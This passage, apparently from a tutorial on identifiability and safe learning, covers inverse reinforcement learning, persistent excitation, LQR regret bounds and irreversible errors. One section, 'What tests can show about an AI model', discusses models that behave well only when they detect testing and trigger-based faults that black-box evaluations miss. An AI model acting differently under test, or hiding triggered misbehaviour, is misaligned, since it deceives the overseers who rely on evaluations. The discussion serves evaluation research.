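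Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much remains unknown for an agent that chooses better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones. If $T(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to $s'$, then for any function $v$ whatsoever the reward

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)v(s') + v(s)$$

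produces the observed policy. The constant $\lambda$ measures how random the agent's choices are, and $v(s)$ turns out to be the value of being in state $s$. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 40 unknown rewards. A complete record of the policy gives 30 independent numbers and leaves 10 free, one for each state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that richer data from the same setting can't reduce this ambiguity.

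This ambiguity arises because an agent may take an action for its immediate reward or for the place it leads to. A driver who always takes the coast road may enjoy the view or may only want to reach the beach at the end. If a shorter inland road to the beach opens, the driver's next choice helps show which. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments, or two agents with the same reward but different discount rates, are enough to determine the reward up to a constant if they differ in the right way. The second environment serves the same purpose as the second gain in the boiler example.

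Observing an agent that avoids danger also leaves part of its reward unknown. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the reward for events the observed policy never produces can change arbitrarily without changing the behavior. A record of careful driving therefore doesn't show how the driver would rank two kinds of crash.

### Choosing the environment

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) examines how much an experimenter can learn by choosing the environment. In each state, a person can either stay forever or move to a reference state whose reward is zero. The experimenter adds a known bonus or penalty for staying. If the person stays, the hidden reward plus this adjustment is at least zero, and if the person leaves, it is at most zero. Each demonstration halves the range of possible rewards for every state at once. If the rewards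 lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations bring the error below 0.01.

The speed depends on the experimenter being free to set any task, which Amin and colleagues call a strong assumption. To measure how much a driver dislikes crashing, the experimenter would have to offer the driver a bonus for crashing. The method also assumes that the person always chooses optimally.

When someone else sets the tasks, Amin and colleagues can no longer guarantee identification. Instead, they bound the number of tasks in which the learner proposes a policy noticeably worse than the person's own. The bound is of order $d^2\log(d/\epsilon)$ for $d$ states and a tolerance of $\epsilon$. This is reassuring if the person reviews each proposal before anyone carries it out. Without that review, the bound offers little reassurance when a single mistake could be fatal.

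New environments are also no cure if the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns rewards into behavior and contains all the agent's biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, $p(R)$. At least three absurd explanations fit any policy:

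- The agent wants nothing and follows the policy regardless.
- The agent gets a reward for each action it takes and greedily collects it.
- The agent gets a penalty for each action it takes and greedily seeks penalties.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations would not exclude the absurd ones, which are among the simplest. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Each absurd explanation needs little more than a description of the policy itself, whereas a realistic one has to describe human biases as well as human wants. Reversing both the planner and the reward also gives an explanation about as simple as the original, but with opposite preferences. They call this part of the argument semi-formal because program length depends on the programming language, and they have to assume a "reasonable"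 one. If they are right, an observer needs assumptions about what people want or how they err that behavior alone can't supply.

### What tests can show about an AI model

Developers test an AI model to learn how it will act elsewhere, usually when customers use it. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how far an observer could predict this under three generous assumptions: the observer knows what the model is trying to maximize, the model does maximize it, and the model is right about the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer watches it.

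In Bellot and colleagues' main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure may be in either of two states. They construct two internal models of the disease that make the same predictions about each treatment in ordinary patients. But if another drug holds the patients' blood pressure in one state, the models disagree. Under one, the expected benefit would be 0.2 for the first treatment and 0.8 for the second. Under the other, it would be 0.8 for the first and 0.4 for the second. An observer who doesn't know which internal model the AI has can't tell which treatment it will choose.

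Other changes are more predictable. Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition under which an observer can rule out at least one of the AI's decisions after a specified change, and watching the AI in several environments makes the prediction tighter. But if the AI learns only that something about its environment has changed, and not what, no amount of earlier behavior lets the observer rule out any decision. The predictions also fail without some link between the goal the observer assumes and the AI's actual goal. *Math for AI safety* (2026) similarly explains that an observer can infer an agent's world model from its policy if the agent can reach a wide range of known goals, but cannot recover an unknown goal and an unknown world model together from behavior without further assumptions.

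*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies the definition of identifiability to safety tests. The unknown $\theta$ is now a full description of how a model would behave in every possible interaction. The paper's theorem assumes that testers see only a finite set of interactions, that models can respond to signs that they are being tested, and that at least two possible models agree on everything the testers see but differ elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test of behavior alone can determine which of those models the testers have.

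The third assumption already contains most of this conclusion, and Santos-Grueiro says that the theorem is not a universal impossibility result. How much the theorem matters in practice depends on whether a model that behaves well only under test is realistic. Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to behave roughly this way, which shows that such models can exist but not that ordinary training produces them.

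A second result in the same paper is more useful to a tester, because it limits how much a model's behavior can change between testing and deployment. If the model can't detect any difference between the two, it can't act differently in them, and if it has only a weak clue, it can act only slightly differently. For example, if a model could guess correctly 60% of the time whether it was being tested, with both cases equally common, the probability of any given action could differ by at most about 20 percentage points.

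Even a model that makes no attempt to recognize tests may contain a fault that the tests rarely touch. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers models that misbehave only on certain trigger inputs, which appear with probability $\varepsilon$ in testing and a larger probability $\delta$ in deployment. If testers draw $m$ inputs at random and see only the outputs, then for any method of estimating the risk of deployment there is a case where the average error is at least

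$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

where $L$ is the extra harm on a trigger input, on a scale from 0 to 1. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, 10,000 tests have only about a 1% chance of including a trigger, while three million have about a 95% chance. This is a shortage of data. But if $\varepsilon$ is zero, the bound no longer depends on $m$. With triggers in 20% of real use and $L = 1$, an average error of at least 5 percentage points remains after any number of tests.

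Srivastava's proposed solution is a *probe*, a tool that tries to detect from the model's internal workings whether a trigger is active. If the probe is right 90% of the time, both when a trigger is active and when none is, Srivastava's formula requires about 62,000 samples to estimate the risk to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. The probe serves the same purpose as prior knowledge in the boiler example. Somebody must first establish how accurate it is, and the evaluator also gets access to inputs from real deployment.

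Verification can also fail for reasons unrelated to missing evidence. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) assumes that the verifier has the system's complete program, and proves that no general procedure can certify every highly capable system without errors, omissions or impractical amounts of computation. More computing power might help with a particular program, but it would not help a technician who has records from only one gain. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), which surveys both kinds of limit, acknowledges that restricted systems and particular safety properties may still be easy to verify.

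### Does the learner need to identify everything?

One can object that all this demands too much. The technician wants a boiler that runs well, and the values of $a$ and $b$ matter only so far as they affect that. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this objection into a precise test. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a reward function $R$ would produce, and $g(R)$ whatever the learner wants to compute from it, such as the best policy. The data are good enough if

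$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \ \text{ implies } \ g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

The learner may then be unable to choose between many reward functions, but they all recommend the same thing.

In control theory the objection often succeeds. Suppose a noiseless boiler starts with a deviation of 1, the technician applies $u = -0.5$, and the next deviation is 0.5. Infinitely many systems fit this single measurement, but the rule $u = -0.5x$ stabilizes all of them. *On the sample complexity of stabilizing linear dynamical systems from data* (2022) describes the general result that a learner can find a stabilizing controller from fewer measurements than it would need to identify the system. *Optimal Adaptive Control of Linear Stochastic Systems with Quadratic Cost Function* (2024) presents a controller that becomes optimal in the long run even if some of its parameter estimates never converge to the truth. That controller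 does add a gradually shrinking disturbance to make sure it learns the components it needs.

But the learner needs one controller that works for every candidate system, and there may be none even when each system has a good controller of its own. *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (2023) gives an example in which the data show that $b = 1$ but allow any value of $a$. A rule of the form $u = Kx$ can stabilize any one of these systems, but $K$ must lie between −2 and 0 when $a = 1$ and between 0 and 2 when $a = -1$, so no single rule works for both. It is also less clear whether a learner that can't observe the whole state can find a stabilizing controller without data that identify the system. *Data informativity* (2019) gives a condition for finding one in that case, but data that meet it also identify the system, and the paper leaves open whether weaker data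 would be enough.

The objection also works only for decisions that the data support. The record at a gain of 0.5 supports keeping that gain, but if $b$ could be anything, it supports no other. At 0.5, the variance of the pressure in both systems in the table is a third higher than under the best gain, which is 1 for the first system and 2/3 for the second. A technician who can accept that extra variance does not need to identify the system.

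Similarly, a developer may not need to know an AI model's goals if the only decision is whether to release it for the uses the tests covered, with the same tools and restrictions. Even then, the developer has to assume that the model behaves the same way in real use as it did in the tests. If the developer later gives the model new tools or lets it act without approval, two models with identical test results may behave differently, and those results can't show which one the developer has.

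## Persistent excitation: how much disturbance learning needs

A technician who does need to identify the boiler still has to decide how hard to disturb it. Adding a tiny signal to the control would let the technician distinguish the candidate systems, but perhaps only after years. A large signal would do this quickly but push the pressure off target at every step.

Control theorists describe how informative an experiment is with a condition called *persistent excitation*. In the boiler's equation, $x_{k+1} = ax_k + bu_k + w_k$, the unknown numbers $a$ and $b$ multiply the deviation $x_k$ and the control $u_k$. Engineers put these two known quantities in a list, $\phi_k = (x_k, u_k)$, and call it the *regressor*. The data are persistently exciting if there is some window length $N$ and some number $\alpha > 0$ such that, for every starting step $j$,

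$$\sum_{k=j}^{j+N-1} \phi_k\phi_k^\top \ge \alpha I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The inequality means that for any direction $d$ of length 1, the squares of $\phi_k^\top d$ add up to at least $\alpha$ over the window.

Each direction $d$ represents a way the parameter estimate can be wrong. If the technician's estimate of $(a, b)$ is off by an amount $\epsilon$ in direction $d$, the predicted next deviation is off by $\epsilon\,\phi_k^\top d$. Over one window, the squares of these prediction errors add up to at least $\alpha\epsilon^2$. Every error in the parameters therefore affects the predictions in every window, and $\alpha$ sets the minimum size of this effect. *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches* (2021) gives the condition in continuous time, with an integral in place of the sum, and restates the classical result that a standard adaptive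 controller's estimates converge to the true values when the condition holds.

"Persistent" means that this must hold in every time window, so one vigorous test on the first day followed by years of quiet operation does not qualify. That test may be all the technician needs if $a$ and $b$ never change, but if the valve wears, the test results go out of date.

Ordinary feedback fails the condition however much the pressure moves. Under the rule $u_k = -Kx_k$ the regressor is $x_k(1, -K)$, so every data point lies on one line through the origin, and the matrix is

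$$\sum_k x_k^2 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -K \\ -K & K^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has rank one, so its determinant is zero. The regressor contributes $Kx_k - Kx_k = 0$ in the direction of $(K, 1)$ at every step. With $K = 0.5$, $a$ rises by 0.5 whenever $b$ rises by 1 along this direction, which gives the family of indistinguishable boilers from the closed-loop example. Stronger random noise makes the pressure vary more, but it only spreads the data points further along the same line.

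If the technician adds a signal $v_k$ to the control, the combination $Kx_k + u_k$ equals $v_k$ instead of zero, so all the information in the hidden direction comes from the added signal. Suppose the gain is 0.5 and the signal has variance 0.01. When the direction is scaled to length 1, the squared values along it sum to about 0.8 over 100 steps, so $\alpha$ can't be much above 0.8 for windows of that length.

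### How many frequencies an input needs

Engineers often add sine waves instead of random signals, and a linear system needs at least one frequency for every two unknown parameters. When a sine wave drives a stable linear system, every signal in the system settles into a sine wave of the same frequency, though sizes and timing differ. Each of these waves is a mixture of one sine and one cosine, so the regressor moves within a plane, however many components it has. One frequency can therefore excite at most two directions, and ten unknown coefficients need at least five frequencies. A constant push excites only one direction. This count ignores random noise, which may excite some directions by itself. Even with the minimum number of frequencies, $\alpha$ is tiny over a short window if two of them are nearly equal, because they look like one.

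Simple conditions on the input can ensure persistent excitation in linear systems with constant parameters, but nobody has found such conditions for nonlinear systems, according to *Decentralized Adaptive Control for Collaborative Manipulation of Rigid Bodies* (2020), a paper on robots that move an object together. In practice, engineers use signals with many frequencies and hope that this is enough.

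### What happens when excitation fades

Good control removes excitation. Once the pressure sits at its target, $x_k$ and $u_k$ are both close to zero, and new measurements contain little except noise. This matters for controllers that discount old data to follow a changing system. Rantzer's dual controller, for example, multiplies its stored record by a forgetting factor at each step. With a factor of 0.99, a measurement from 500 steps ago has less than 1% of the weight of a new one. After a long quiet spell, such a controller's estimates may depend mostly on noise and start to wander, which engineers call *parameter drift*.

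Suppose the true boiler has $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, and the controller uses the gain $a/b$, which would bring the expected next deviation to zero. The correct gain is then 0.67. If the estimate of $b$ drifts down to 1.5 during a quiet spell, the controller computes a gain of 1.33, and nobody notices because there is no deviation to correct. Then a disturbance raises the pressure by one unit. Each step now multiplies the deviation by $2 - 3 \times 1.33$, or about −2, so it goes from 1 to −2, then 4, then −8.

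These swings are very informative. They are large compared with the noise, and the gain changes as the controller revises its estimates, so the data points no longer lie on one line. The estimates return to roughly the right values, the pressure settles, and the next quiet spell begins. Control theorists call such episodes *bursting*. The swings in effect replace the experiment that the technician omitted, but nobody chose their timing or size.

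*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) reports that bursting can arise in any system that is identified and controlled at the same time, if there are disturbances and no persistent excitation. It adds that an adaptive controller is robust when there is enough excitation relative to the disturbances, but that too little leaves its estimates away from the true values. Rantzer proves that his controller keeps a system stable if the system's unmodeled behavior is no larger than the excitation level, a number between 0 and 1, times a measure of how easily the system can be stabilized. Halving the excitation therefore halves the guaranteed tolerance, though Rantzer regards the bounds as conservative.

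Designers can limit drift without disturbing the system. *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression* (2026) discusses several ways to do this for flexible structures, where excitation fades as the controller damps the vibration. The designer can confine the estimates to a bounded set or add a "leakage" term to the update rule, though leakage may bias the estimates. The paper's own method freezes the estimates once a running average of the vibration falls below a chosen threshold. This stops the drift but also prevents the controller from learning that the structure has changed.

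### The price of learning

A learner that skips the added signal and acts only on its current estimates may never correct them. Suppose the loss at each step is $x_k^2 + u_k^2$, which counts both deviation and control effort, and the noise has variance 1. The true boiler has $a = 1.618$ and $b = 2$, but the learner's estimates have settled at $a = 1$ and $b = 1$. The best gain for the estimated boiler is about 0.618. Under that gain, both boilers have a closed-loop coefficient of 0.382, so the learner's predictions are as accurate as they can be and it has no reason to change anything. The best gain for the true boiler is about 0.70. The learner's average loss is 1.618 per step, where 1.564 was possible. The excess adds up to about 540 over 10,000 steps and keeps growing.

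Ydstie and Cai (2022), in *Machinelearning and Adaptive Model Predictive Control*, call this stable but suboptimal outcome a conflict between estimation and control, a phrase they take from the control theorist Jan Willem Polderman. They also looked at Q-learning, which adjusts the control rule without first estimating a model. It guaranteed neither optimality nor stability without added excitation.

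So the learner has to add a signal, and the best size for it follows from a short calculation. Let the signal be random with variance $v$, and let the task last $T$ steps. Leaving out constant factors:

1. The signal disturbs the system at every step, which costs about $v$ each time and $vT$ in total.
2. After $t$ steps the signal has contributed about $vt$ of information in the hidden direction, so the squared error of the estimate is about $1/(vt)$.
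3. An error in the estimate gives a slightly wrong gain. The best gain lies at the bottom of the cost curve, where the curve is flat, so a small error in the gain costs an amount proportional to its square. The loss at step $t$ is then also about $1/(vt)$.
4. Adding $1/t$ over all steps up to $T$ gives about $\log T$, so estimation error costs about $(\log T)/v$ in total.

The regret is therefore roughly

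$$vT + \frac{\log T}{v}$$

As $v$ increases, the first term grows and the second shrinks. Ignoring constants and logarithms, both equal $\sqrt{T}$ when $v = 1/\sqrt{T}$. For 10,000 steps, the same approximation gives this tradeoff:

| Variance $v$ of the added signal | Cost of the signal | Cost of estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 |

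At the best setting, the total is about 200, or 0.02 per step. Over a million steps, the best variance is 0.001 and the total is about 2,000, or 0.002 per step. The total loss from learning keeps growing as the task gets longer, but the average loss per step falls toward zero.

A learner that doesn't know $T$ can start with a larger signal and let its variance shrink like $1/\sqrt{t}$. *Safe Linear-Quadratic Dual Control with Almost Sure Performance Guarantee* (Lu and Mo, 2021) shows that with this schedule the error in the estimated parameters shrinks at nearly the rate $t^{-1/4}$, and the gap between the policy in use and the best one at nearly the rate $t^{-1/2}$. At step 10,000, $t^{-1/4}$ is 0.1 and $t^{-1/2}$ is 0.01. Such a signal is not persistently exciting, since its contribution to a window of fixed length eventually falls below any $\alpha$. It works because the parameters are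 constant and the learner keeps using all its past data. If the parameters drift, the signal can't fade, and the total performance lost to it grows in proportion to $T$.

### Why no cleverer method avoids it

The calculation covers one crude method, in which the learner adds random noise to a certainty-equivalent controller. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, prove that for any algorithm and nearly every linear system with quadratic cost (a linear quadratic regulator, or LQR), there is a similar system on which the algorithm's regret is at least of order $\sqrt{T}$. This refutes some researchers' conjecture that a better method could reduce regret to the order of $\log T$.

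The proof relies on the hidden direction. If a boiler has optimal gain $K$, raising its $b$ by a small amount $\Delta$ and its $a$ by $K\Delta$ gives a second boiler that produces the same data under the gain $K$. The two boilers' optimal gains, however, differ by an amount proportional to $\Delta$. With $T = 10{,}000$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, and again ignoring constants, a learner that treats the boilers alike loses about $\Delta^2$, or 0.01, per step on one of them, for a total of 100. To tell them apart, it needs to add signals whose squares sum to about $1/\Delta^2$, which also raises its loss by about 100.

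Simchowitz and Foster also prove that the crude method achieves the best possible rate. With $d_x$ components in the state and $d_u$ inputs, their upper and lower bounds both grow like

$$\sqrt{d_u^2\, d_x\, T}$$

up to logarithms. A system with ten state components and three inputs has about 9.5 times the price of the boiler by this formula. Most of the difference comes from the number of hidden directions, $d_x d_u$. The system's own noise reveals everything else quickly, and learning it adds only about $d_x^2\log T$.

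The rate gives little information about the actual loss for a particular system. Simchowitz and Foster bound the loss from estimation error by a constant times the squared error. For the boiler with $a = b = 1$, that constant is about 6,700, but the true loss is less than three times the squared error if the error is small. Ziemann and Sandberg (2022), in *Regret Lower Bounds for Learning Linear Quadratic Gaussian Systems*, find that systems that are hard to control are also hard to learn to control. They cite their own later work, in which this difficulty can increase the regret exponentially.

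### When ordinary operation is informative enough

Ziemann and Sandberg state the general principle that a policy gathers as much information as the optimal policy would, plus an amount at most on the order of its own regret. A learner therefore has to incur regret only to get information that the optimal policy would not have gathered. In some problems, the optimal policy gathers all the information the learner needs.

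Cassel, Cohen and Koren (2020) prove this for two cases in *Logarithmic Regret for Learning Linear Quadratic Regulators Efficiently*. In the first, the technician already knows the strength of the control, $b$. Subtracting $bu_k$ from the next deviation leaves $ax_k + w_k$, in which only $a$ is unknown, and the boiler's own noise keeps $x_k$ moving. The squared error in the estimate of $a$ therefore falls like $1/t$ with no added signal, and the losses add up to a power of $\log T$.

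If instead the technician knows $a$, subtracting $ax_k$ leaves $bu_k + w_k$. The control $-Kx_k$ keeps varying too, so the technician can learn $b$ from ordinary operation. But this fails if the best gain is close to zero, because the best policy then applies very little control. Cassel and colleagues prove that regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ is then unavoidable, even if the system has only one state and one input and the learner knows $a$ exactly. *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification* (2024) also subtracts the known part of the dynamics, and recovers the logarithmic rates in a more general framework.

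The saving appears only after many steps. Cassel and colleagues' guarantee is of order $(\log T)^2$, which is 85 at 10,000 steps, compared with 100 for $\sqrt{T}$. At a million steps, the figures are 191 and 1,000.

In another favorable case, the data leave the parameters ambiguous, but this does no harm. If the objective penalizes only deviation and not control effort, the best gain is $a/b$. Under that gain, the boilers that fit the data are exactly those with the same ratio $a/b$, so they all have the same best gain. Ziemann and Sandberg cite a 1986 result by Michel Gevers and Lennart Ljung that the best experiment for designing such a controller is to run that controller. The conflict in the earlier example appeared only because the objective also penalized control effort.

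All these results assume that the learner starts with a controller that keeps the system stable. Even so, according to Cassel and colleagues, earlier analyses left a small probability that the algorithm would fail with very large, possibly exponentially large, regret. Their own algorithm checks for signs of instability and, if it finds any, returns permanently to the starting controller. Lu and Mo's controller temporarily stops using its estimates when the state or the gain grows too large, and relies on the system's own stability during that time. They prove that the learner never uses a policy with infinite long-run cost, but they do not prove that the state stays below any particular limit.

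### What a safety constraint adds

A limit on the pressure seems bound to increase regret, because the learner can no longer choose any signal it likes and must leave a margin below the limit for whatever it doesn't yet know. The first guarantees for learners under such limits supported this expectation. Sarah Dean and colleagues in 2019 and Yingying Li and colleagues in 2021 designed safe algorithms with regret of order $T^{2/3}$, which is about 464 at 10,000 steps and 10,000 at a million.

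Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, prove the same rate for a simple algorithm. The learner first explores for $1/\nu^2$ steps, which reduces its error to about $\nu$. From then on, it computes the control that looks best and checks whether that control would break the limit for any system within the remaining error. If so, the learner changes the control just enough to stay within the limit for all of them.

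These corrections can make small errors more expensive. Without a limit, a small error costs about its square, because the cost curve is flat at the best gain. But a limit that matters holds the controller away from the bottom of the curve, where the cost has a slope. A margin of size $\nu$ can then cost about $\nu$ at every step. The total is

$$\frac{1}{\nu^2} + \nu T$$

which is lowest, up to constants, at $\nu = T^{-1/3}$, where both parts are $T^{2/3}$.

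However, the limit also produces information. Suppose that $a = b = 1$, the gain is 0.618, and the expected next deviation must not exceed 0.5. The ordinary rule meets this limit when the current deviation is below about 1.31. Above that, the controller must apply a larger correction, $u = 0.5 - x$.

| Deviation $x$ | Control under the ordinary rule | Control under the limit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
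| 1 | −0.62 | −0.62 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.24 | −1.50 | −0.26 |
| 3 | −1.85 | −2.50 | −0.65 |

The limited controller's data points no longer lie on one line through the origin, so the excitation matrix has rank two. The last column has the same effect as an added signal $v_k$. With noise of variance 1, the deviation exceeds 1.31 on roughly one step in ten, so the signal keeps recurring. The signal adds no regret, because the reference policy, which knows the system, must obey the same limit and makes the same corrections. Schiffer and Janson call this "free exploration".

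In the 2024 paper they prove that free exploration brings the regret down to order $\sqrt{T}$, but only if the noise is large enough, relative to the limits, to make the constraint bind regularly. For smaller noise they could guarantee only $T^{2/3}$. A second paper with the same main title, Schiffer and Janson (2025), removes this condition for one natural class of controllers, those that follow a linear rule except where the limit forces a correction. The algorithm explores for about $\sqrt{T}$ steps, which brings its error down to about $T^{-1/4}$, and then compares the size of the noise with the limits:

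- If the noise is small, the limit rarely matters. The algorithm uses the best unconstrained controller and corrects it when necessary. It has to do so on at most about $T^{-1/4}$ of the steps, at a cost of about $T^{-1/4}$ each time. At 10,000 steps, that is a tenth of the steps at a cost of 0.1 each, for a total of 100.
- If the noise is large, the limit binds on a constant fraction of the steps. The estimation error then shrinks like $t^{-1/2}$ with no added signal, whereas the unconstrained learner manages only about $t^{-1/4}$. Errors cost more than they would without a limit, but they also shrink faster, and the losses again add up to about $\sqrt{T}$.

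Schiffer and Janson therefore show that, in their setting, a safety constraint need not make regret grow faster. Regret can't grow more slowly in general, because a very loose limit leaves the unconstrained problem, where Simchowitz and Foster's lower bound applies. They also measure regret against a stricter standard than Dean's and Li's groups, who used the best safe controller with a purely linear rule. That can be a poor standard when, for example, the upper limit is close and the lower one is far away, because a linear rule still has to treat both sides alike.

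The result covers only systems with one state and one input. In higher dimensions, a controller may be unable to return the system to the safe region in one step, and Schiffer and Janson leave open whether $\sqrt{T}$ is possible for all kinds of noise in that setting.

The constraint also applies to the expected next state, not the state itself, because Gaussian noise can take any value and no controller could keep the actual state within fixed limits with certainty. If the expected deviation is right at the limit of 0.5 and the noise has variance 1, the actual deviation exceeds 1.5 about 16% of the time. When the noise has a known bound, a designer can keep the actual state within its limit by subtracting the bound from that limit and constraining the expected state to what remains. Even the constraint on the expected state holds only with high probability, because noisy data may mislead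 the learner.

The learner has to know a good deal at the start. It needs the limits, ranges that contain $a$ and $b$, the distribution of the noise, and the number of steps. It also needs an initial controller that keeps the expected state within the limits, with a small margin for random pushes. Schiffer and Janson argue that requiring such a controller is only slightly stronger than requiring that safe learning be possible at all. A binding limit helps the technician learn how the pressure responds to the valve, but not whether the boiler would burst above that limit.

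*Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control of the Constrained Linear Quadratic* (Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh, 2026) extends the $\sqrt{T}$ rate to systems with many states and inputs. The algorithm starts from a known linear policy that is stable and satisfies the constraints with some margin. It computes the policy that would be best if the unknown parts of the system were as favorable as the data allow, then mixes in the known policy until it can verify that the result is safe. The paper assumes Gaussian noise and allows a set probability of violating the constraint at each step. If that probability is 1%, the system may cross the limit 100 times on average in 10,000 steps, so the guarantee suits a limit that the system can cross and recover from.

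## Irreversible errors: proofs that safe learning can be impossible

All the regret bounds for the boiler assume that the technician can keep running it after a mistake. A technician who crosses the pressure limit on 1% of 10,000 steps can still end with low regret if the boiler survives each crossing. If the first crossing bursts it, the technician learns where the limit was but can't run the boiler again.

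### Why most guarantees assume recovery

A learner can try everything and still do well in the long run if the loss from each trial is bounded. Suppose a machine has 1,000 settings, one of which gives a reward of 1 per step while the others give nothing. Hutter (2000), in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, uses a problem of this kind to show how many errors a learner can make when it doesn't know the right answer. Whatever order the learner tries the settings in, the right one may come last, after 999 failures. But over a million steps, those failures lose less than 0.1% of the possible reward. Theorists call regret *sublinear* if it grows more slowly than the number of steps $T$, so that the average regret per step falls toward zero.

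Each of the usual assumptions limits how much reward a mistake can lose. In a *bandit problem*, where an action earns a reward but doesn't change the situation, it is enough to bound the expected loss from each action. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) needs a further assumption, because each action also affects the next state, and one bad action can lead to a state in which every later reward is poor. If the process restarts after every 50 steps, a mistake loses at most 50 steps of reward. If it is ergodic and moving between the two states farthest apart takes 200 steps on average, a mistake loses roughly 200 steps of reward.

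A ceiling on the loss from mistakes matters even when the learner can always recover. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) constructs two nearly identical environments, each with two states and two actions. The learner must visit the second state to do well in the first environment, but exploring this way in the second environment loses reward of order $B$. A learner that doesn't know in advance how much a mistake can lose, and that keeps its regret below $T/2$ over $T$ steps in the first environment, must have regret of order $B$ in the second. This loss is negligible when $B$ is 100 and the task lasts a million steps. If $B$ grew in proportion to $T$, the learner would lose a fixed share of the possible reward in one of the two environments, however long the task.

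*Online Resource Allocation with an Endogenous Markov State* (2026) proves a similar result for a model in which someone hands out a limited resource and each decision also affects what happens later. No algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret throughout this model unless the best policy can lead from any state to any other. In the paper's counterexample, the regret over $T$ steps is at least $T/4$, or 2,500 over 10,000 steps.

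Cohen and colleagues compare two convenient assumptions, that errors are recoverable and that noise is Gaussian. An algorithm built for Gaussian noise often does only slightly worse with real noise, but one built for a world without traps may fail catastrophically in a world that has them.

### Heaven or Hell

The Heaven or Hell problem gives the simplest impossibility proof. The learner has two untried actions and can't tell which one leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and which leads to a reward of 0.

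Suppose the learner picks the first action with probability $p$. Its expected regret over $T$ steps is $(1-p)T$ if the first action is the good one and $pT$ if it is the bad one. The larger of these is at least $T/2$ for every $p$, so the learner can't guarantee an expected regret below 5,000 over 10,000 steps. Hutter gives the argument for a learner that doesn't randomize, which has a regret of $T$ in one of the two worlds. Choosing by a fair coin toss lowers the worst-case expected regret to $T/2$.

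Here a single trial answers the question completely, but only after the one decision the answer could have improved. This differs from the difficulty with the boiler's hidden parameters, where years of records could leave the question open.

A safe third action would prevent the catastrophe but not the regret. If it gives a reward of 0.5 at every step, a learner that always takes it gets $T/2$ less reward than someone who knows which action is good.

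*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) sorts the theoretical literature by the assumption each paper makes to get around this problem. Most papers assume that the learner can recover from any error. A smaller group assumes that the learner already knows enough to avoid disaster, and a few papers let it ask someone for help.

### A learner that can decline to act

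Liaw and Plaut study how well a learner can do with no help and little prior knowledge if it can always choose to do nothing. Suppose the plant has an operating routine that works well under ordinary conditions. Each day the technician checks conditions such as the outside temperature and coal quality, then either *commits* by running the routine or *abstains* by leaving the boiler cold.

The day's conditions are a point $x$ in a space with $n$ dimensions. The origin stands for fully familiar conditions, and distance from it measures how unfamiliar the day is. Abstaining pays exactly 0 and reveals nothing about what committing would have paid. Committing pays $r(x)$, which is never more than 1 but can be any negative number. Two assumptions connect the familiar with the unfamiliar. The routine earns something at the origin, so $r(0) > 0$, and the reward changes at a bounded rate $L$:

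$$|r(x) - r(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

With $L = 1$, the loss from running the routine is less than 5 on a day 5 units from the origin, but could be nearly 1,000 on a day 1,000 units away.

Many standard algorithms begin by trying each action once, whatever the conditions. Suppose a technician does this when $L = 1$ and the reward is $1 - \|x\|$. The first day's distance from the origin is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. The expected loss from the first commit is then

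$$\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac14 \cdot 3 + \tfrac18 \cdot 7 + \dots$$

The terms are 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, approaching 1, so the sum is infinite, although half the time the technician loses only 1. Liaw and Plaut prove that there is a reward function with this effect whenever the average distance is infinite. Waiting a fixed number of days first doesn't help, and neither does committing on the first day with some fixed probability. But the result requires an infinite average distance. If no day is more than 5 units from the origin, the technician loses less than 5 on the first commit, so exploring recklessly is acceptable.

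A technician who considers distance avoids this loss, but may then never learn anything. For their second proof, Liaw and Plaut suppose that the task lasts $T$ days and that each day is at distance $T$. Two worlds fit the assumptions. The routine yields 1 everywhere in the good world, but $1 - LT$ at that distance in the bad one. With $L = 1$ and $T = 100$, the losses are as follows.

| Technician | Loss in the good world | Loss in the bad world |
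|---|---|---|
| Never commits | 100 | 0 |
| Commits exactly once | 99 | 99 |
| Commits every day | 0 | 9,900 |

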